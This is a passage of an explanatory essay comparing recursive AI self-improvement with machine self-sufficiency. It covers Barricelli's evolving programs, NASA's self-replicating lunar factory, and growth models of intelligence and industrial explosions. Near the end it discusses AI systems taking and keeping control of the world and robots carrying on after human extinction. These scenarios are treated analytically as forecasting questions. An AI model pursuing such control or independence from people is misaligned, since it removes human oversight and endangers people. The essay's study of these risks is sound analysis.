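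He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number in a particular place nearby. In 1953 he ran this version on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he had joined von Neumann's group. The numbers formed groups whose members could reproduce only together. Over thousands of generations some of these groups replaced others, and the later groups survived better in direct contests.

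In Barricelli's experiments in 1959 and 1960, groups of numbers competing for the same space had to play a simple game for it, with part of each group serving as its strategy. In several runs, the share of groups that played with some skill increased. The results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that stopped its host from improving further. Barricelli had built only one game into the system, so a group that mastered it had nothing else to get better at. His experiments show that selection can improve machines that understand nothing, but that the improvement depends heavily on what their environment rewards.

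### A factory on the moon

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA proposed a factory that would grow and reproduce without becoming more intelligent. Rockets would deliver a 100-ton "seed" to the moon. Using only local materials, it would expand into a complete factory that could make useful products, more machinery and further factories like itself. Because new factories would help build others, output would rise at an increasing rate. The system would largely remove the need for human construction crews, who are expensive to send and would be in danger there.

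The main engineering problem was what the team called closure, the factory's ability to supply all the materials, parts and assembly methods it needs. NASA's report gives the example of a robot that reproduces by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. That is easy because someone else has already built nearly all of the second robot. On the moon, every part the factory couldn't make would have to come from Earth. If humans disappeared, robots would face the same problem with the chips they need, but would have no outside supplier.

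The team expected some later factories to differ from the original. They could be better, larger or differently organized "by remote design and control", to suit changing human requirements. People on Earth would supply the improved designs, and the factories would build them. If people stopped sending new designs, the factories could keep multiplying with the old ones until they ran short of materials or room.

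The proposal was a feasibility study, and nobody has carried it out. In the same year, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* outlined a 20-year development and demonstration programme. Four decades later, *The Next Evolution* reported that nobody had yet built a large self-reproducing machine of the kind NASA or von Neumann had in mind. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) describes simple mechanical replicators from the 1950s and later ones made of LEGO, but these only join ready-made pieces.

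According to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the first chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, researchers working on self-reproducing factories usually regard evolution as a danger, because the machines might develop abilities that their makers didn't expect and couldn't control.

### Selection compared with design

Selection favours whatever leaves more copies. If a robot could build copies faster by leaving out their cameras, robots without cameras might take over the population even if they were worse at everything else. A designer can aim for something different, such as a robot that does better research but takes longer to build. Selection may favour intelligence where it helps machines survive, as it presumably did among the ancestors of humans, but it may equally favour a parasite like the one in Barricelli's experiment.

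Selection also needs more failures and more time than design does. The numbers in this example are invented. In the earlier population of 1,000 robots, factories replace 200 a year. One new robot in a hundred has a new random error in its drawings, and one error in 1,000 is useful. Robots with the useful error increase by 10 per cent relative to the others in every five-year generation. A second population has no random errors, but one robot can design. One in ten of its designs brings the same improvement, and building and testing ten prototypes takes a year.

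| | Selection | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Altered robots per useful change | 1,000 | 10 |
| Useless or harmful changes among them | 999 | 9 |
| Average time to find the useful change | 500 years | 1 year |
| Further time until half the robots have it | About 360 years | 2.5 years |

Selection takes about 860 years, if no accident destroys the first improved robot before it can reproduce, while design takes three and a half. Even if the useful error appeared on the first day, selection would take about 360 years, because the improved robots would have to outbreed the others, whereas a designer can change the drawings for every new robot at once.

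Different assumptions could make selection much faster. If a generation took an hour, as it might for very small machines or for software, the useful error would reach half the population in about three days. A larger population would produce useful errors more often. Selection can also find improvements that no designer would think of, including some that nobody understands. *The Next Evolution* points out that people can't foresee every situation a machine will meet, so machines that learn or evolve may cope better than machines with a fixed design.

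Design and selection can also work together. When Claude speeds up the training of a small AI model, it proposes changes it has reason to think will help and keeps those that reduce the measured training time. Engineers do much the same with prototypes. The process counts as design to the extent that the changes to try are not chosen at random.

A designer that improves the next designer can make later improvements come faster. In principle, selection can do this too. In von Neumann's automaton, the tape also describes the constructor that reads it, so the code on the tape could evolve into a better language for describing machines. But a change to the constructor is usually fatal, so selection is a much less reliable way to speed up progress than redesign by a machine that understands what it is changing.

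### Do technologies evolve, or do people evolve them?

In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Piero Scaruffi writes that it would be more accurate to say that people have evolved computers than that computers have evolved. He argues that the development of machines would end if humans became extinct tomorrow. He would say that machines evolve if they survived and built other machines without human intervention, but he knew of none that did.

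Needing another species is a weak reason to deny that something evolves, since Butler's flowers need bees and still evolve. Scaruffi has a better reason, which is that engineers change computers deliberately, expecting the changes to help, whereas flowers vary without anyone planning it. It is therefore fair to say that people drive the evolution of most technology, though AI systems now do some of the engineer's work.

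Scaruffi's conclusion that there has been "zero evolution in machine intelligence" goes too far if programs count as machines. Barricelli wrote the rules, and other people built the computer and kept it running, but the winning strategies came from inheritance, random change and competition. They would have vanished if someone had turned off the computer, so they fail Scaruffi's test, but they evolved in Darwin's sense.

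Scaruffi also mentions the opposite possibility, that technologies evolve and use people to do it. Alien robots in a 1933 story by Laurence Manning find this funny, and describe life on Earth as "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!" On both accounts, people build better machines and the better machines spread. It is hard to think of an observation that would favour one description over the other.

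To meet Scaruffi's standard, machines would have to get their own energy and materials, handle their own repairs, and build other machines unaided. He doesn't require the new machines to differ from the old ones, so robots that made exact copies from the same drawings for a thousand years would qualify, but they wouldn't evolve. To evolve by natural selection, machines would need differences that their offspring could inherit and that affected how many offspring they had.

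The standard is weaker than the test for a singularity because it doesn't require better machines, greater skill at design or shorter cycles. Robots that took 860 years to evolve a slightly better elbow would pass it. But it is stricter in requiring that the machines keep going after people die, so the imagined data centre that produces four better generations a year would fail if people still ran its power station.

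## Can either outcome happen without the other?

A world can have recursive self-improvement, self-sufficiency, both or neither. In the table, self-improvement means that AI systems can design better successors without human researchers.

| | People still run the mines, chip factories and power plants | Machines could carry on without people |
|---|---|---|
| With self-improvement | The imagined data centre produces four better generations a year, while human staff keep the electricity on. | AI systems design better chips and robots, and robots build the factories that make them. If a plague killed everyone, progress would continue. |
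| Without self-improvement | AI systems write reports and steer warehouse robots. People design the next models and repair the grid. | Robots repair and replace one another for a thousand years from the old drawings. |

All four cases are logically possible, but they aren't equally likely, because machines with one ability might use it to gain the other. A superintelligence might work out how to build the robots it lacks, and machines that can run every chip factory could probably do AI research too.

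### Better machines that still need people

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by the work that AI takes over. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, they do the research for better chips, which existing factories can make. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. Only the chip production loop needs robots, so the other two could run while people did all the physical work.

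| Loops in operation | Main delay in the latest loop | Chance that progress would accelerate | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 75% | A further millionfold |
| All three | Years to build factories | About 90% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

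The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The last column measures effective compute, which rises tenfold if a company gets ten times as much computing power or makes its algorithms ten times as efficient.

In recent years, a thousandfold rise in effective compute has improved AI about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. If that continues, better software could produce about four more such jumps, and better chip technology another two. AI could therefore make about six of these jumps while people still worked in every mine and power station.

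Estimates of how much room remains for improvement are very uncertain. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts the gains from software that remain once AI has taken over the research at between a millionfold and 10 quadrillion-fold. The low end would allow only about two jumps. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

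An essay published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technologies, argues that an AI can rewrite its own software but can't change its hardware without human helpers or very capable robots. Self-improvement would therefore reach an upper limit, "and the singularity won't happen". The limit is real, but it might lie far above human ability, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The essay also acknowledges that willing humans could supply the hardware, which people already do for pay. Worn-out hardware wouldn't necessarily stop the process either. AI chips last roughly five to seven years, so a software explosion that lasted two or three years would end before most of them failed.

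Once software and chip designs could improve no further, progress would depend on how fast people could make more chips. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's stock of AI computing power takes almost six years to grow a thousandfold. Part of that growth comes from better chip designs, so it would take longer without them. AI could help by directing human workers, which Forethought estimates might raise physical output about tenfold through more productive workers, better-run firms and office workers who switch to manual jobs. But even ten times as many chips would provide only one of the three tenfold increases that make up a thousandfold rise.

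AI is therefore quite likely to go through a stage of improving itself without being self-sufficient, and a singularity could happen during that stage. The stage is less likely to be permanent. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate software first, chip research second and chip production last, partly because robotics has progressed slowly. Machines would continue to depend on people only if people prevented the last step or machines failed at it.

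### Copying compared with improving

Economists make a similar distinction between machines that copy themselves and machines that get better. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare an economy that automates production with one that automates research. In their simplest model, machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the number of machines, and L is the number of human workers. B is how much each worker produces, and A is how many machines one machine can build in a year. Suppose there are 1,000 machines that never wear out and spend all their time building more.

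| Time | A stays at 1 | A starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 years | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 years | 32,000 | 720,000 |
| 10 years | 1 million | 40 billion |

In the first column of results, the machines never get better, but their number doubles every year. Today's economy can't grow like this because new machines need workers to run them, and nobody can manufacture workers. In the second column, the machines also get better at building machines, so growth speeds up.

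If AI takes over research but people still produce the goods, the result again depends on whether λ (how much extra researchers speed up discovery) is larger than β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). By one estimate for the whole economy, λ is only a third of β, so automated research would not sustain growth by itself. If the human population grew by 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise long-run technological growth from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

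λ may be much larger in particular industries. Trammell and Korinek report estimates implying that λ is five times β in semiconductors and greater than β in AI software. Automated research might therefore cause explosive growth in computing while the rest of the economy grows slowly. They think automating research is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to make that growth extremely explosive.

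Even a temporary burst of research could matter a great deal. By one estimate, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. These virtual researchers might develop the robots that automate production. But they might also need information that only comes from making and using things, in which case they would have to wait for the physical economy to grow.

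When both production and research are automated, growth in the main model heads towards infinity at a definite date, however quickly ideas get harder to find. More machines can do more research, and the research makes machines better at building machines. If technology and the supply of something essential, such as land, are fixed, copying robots eventually stops raising output. A population of identical robots can therefore grow explosively for a while, but it needs better technology to keep growing.

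### The industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, robots build more robots and everything else they need. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast this could go without new technology or recursive self-improvement, assuming only that AI can already do the work that people do.

Binder starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. For example, an economy needs ore, electricity and machinery to make steel, and it needs steel to make machinery. Other tables show how much equipment each industry has. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest such a set of industries can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder replaces the human workers in the tables with robots and computers, and finds that output could double about once a year.

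Robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The pace depends mostly on how quickly the economy can make machinery, metals and buildings.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* accounts for the rising cost of mining and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Under these assumptions, output doubles every 14 months if factories run at emergency levels and every nine months if they never stop. In one illustration where people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 26 and 14 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes that robots can use production methods that suit them better, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

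Forethought also arrives at a first doubling time of about a year, whereas the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting one of its two methods, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be. Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become easier to make. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which Forethought takes as a sign that very advanced machines might double in days or weeks. That would require a great deal of improvement, so it doesn't apply to robots with a fixed design.

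The explosion would begin slowly because today's economy is set up to make consumer goods and has few robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two years to double again.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees, writing that a forecast of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. But he argues that full automation would be hard to prevent once it was possible, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

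In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that growth would be held back by "weak links", the essential tasks that machines still do badly. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good reply if the remaining share is that small, but if people still had to do a third of the work, production could only triple. Even 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. Jones and Tonetti's preliminary results also suggest that past automation helped mostly because it gave tasks to rapidly improving machines, an advantage that robots with a fixed design would lack.

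Readers of Binder's series raise two further problems. One suspects that the most advanced chips would delay growth, perhaps after the fourth doubling, because their production is complex and slow to expand. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he admits he hasn't studied them in detail. The other reader asks who would buy all the goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others reply that countries in an arms race could use almost unlimited output. But if people stay in control and avoid such races, growth might slow long before it reaches a physical limit, because people have enough.

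Binder's calculation is good evidence that a fully automated economy could double every year or two, but much weaker evidence about whether or when such an economy will exist.

### How long could an unchanging population last?

Binder doesn't expect technology to stay fixed for long, because within a few doublings there would be far more AI minds than human ones. Cotra likewise expects self-sufficient AI to quickly train much more capable systems. She leaves an intelligence explosion out of her definition only because she wants a minimal threshold.

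A self-sufficient population of robots might still not improve. Its makers might have forbidden changes to the designs, or each robot might know only one job, with none knowing how to do research. The robots might also have already improved until there was nothing left to gain. In that case, the thousand years of repair would come after a singularity, and someone who saw only the nine hundredth year might not realize that one had happened.

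If such a population kept multiplying, it would soon run short of energy. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. An economy of today's size that doubled its energy use every year would need all of that sunlight in little more than 12 years.

Copper could become a problem even sooner. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that an economy ten times the present size would have to use ore with only about 0.15 per cent. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in less than three and a half years. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

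The usual solution is to replace copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy for the same output. Fitting a larger motor into a robot's elbow would require a new design, so a population of robots that could never change its designs couldn't make the switch.

A robot population that stays the same size can last much longer. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of which is still in use. Suppose the robots needed all of it and lost 1 per cent a year through wear and imperfect recycling. They would have to mine 8 million tonnes a year to replace the loss, and known reserves of 980 million tonnes would last about 120 years. If they needed only a tenth as much, the same reserves would last 1,200 years.

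A small population of robots with the right equipment could also meet its energy needs more easily. Robots that depended on oil would eventually run out of it, since people have already extracted roughly half of what is recoverable. Solar panels could power them for as long as the robots could replace the panels.

A small, careful population of robots with a lasting source of energy could survive for centuries without improving itself. Eventually, though, something would probably happen that its designs couldn't cope with, such as the loss of an essential mine or a change in climate. A large library of existing designs would help. For example, if the robots already had drawings for aluminium motors, they could adapt to a copper shortage without inventing anything.

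A population that met Cotra's full definition and kept growing until it reached hard physical limits would have to change its design along the way, because she expects that much growth to require new science.

### What to watch for

Evidence that one outcome is near may reveal little about the other.

| Observation | Evidence for self-improvement without human researchers | Evidence for self-sufficiency |
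|---|---|---|
| AI progress keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, with no more human researchers | Strong | Weak |
| AI systems produce a better successor after a year without human research | Very strong | Weak |
| A chip factory runs for a year with no staff | Weak | Strong for that factory |
| The number of people AI depends on falls from tens of millions to thousands | Weak | Strong |
| Factories buy millions of humanoid robots without subsidies | Weak | Moderate |

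Economic statistics bear mainly on automated production. Trammell and Korinek say that in data up to 2025, growth wasn't rising and machines were still poor substitutes for workers. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little sign of an explosion. This is evidence against an industrial explosion in progress, but only weak evidence against an approaching software explosion, which could happen inside a few companies before it affected the rest of the economy.

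Cotra and Lee would look for different evidence even of self-sufficiency. Lee watches humanoid robots in particular. He expects people to keep working alongside specialized machines, so if robotics advanced rapidly but few of the robots were humanoid, that would suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation that reduced the number of people AI needs. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next couple of years, she would expect robots to take longer to make AI self-sufficient.

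Lee and Cotra forecast different gaps between the two outcomes. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but his median forecast for self-sufficiency is fifty years. On his view, AI might be able to do its own research four decades before it could survive without people. Cotra expects a gap of only a few years. A company can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers almost at once, but robots, mines and power plants take years to build, and Lee and Cotra disagree about how many.

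The gap might also depend on what a superintelligence could invent. Cotra thinks it might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines, without first needing a world full of robots. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades to develop. If Cotra is right, an intelligence explosion could bring self-sufficiency much sooner, and a forecast of one would have to account for the other.

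### Human extinction

A singularity doesn't require human extinction. The imagined data centre could go through an intelligence explosion while everyone on Earth was alive. If people still ran its power station, their extinction would soon end the explosion. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. Such systems would have a reason to keep those people alive.

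Humans could go extinct without a singularity. A plague or a nuclear war could kill everyone without AI involvement, and any self-sufficient robots might then carry on without improving their designs.

A visitor who found Earth inhabited only by robots couldn't tell from this whether there had been a singularity. The robots' design drawings would be better evidence. If the visitor could put several generations of drawings in order, he or she could see whether the machines had improved, how quickly, and whether they had been improving before the last people died.
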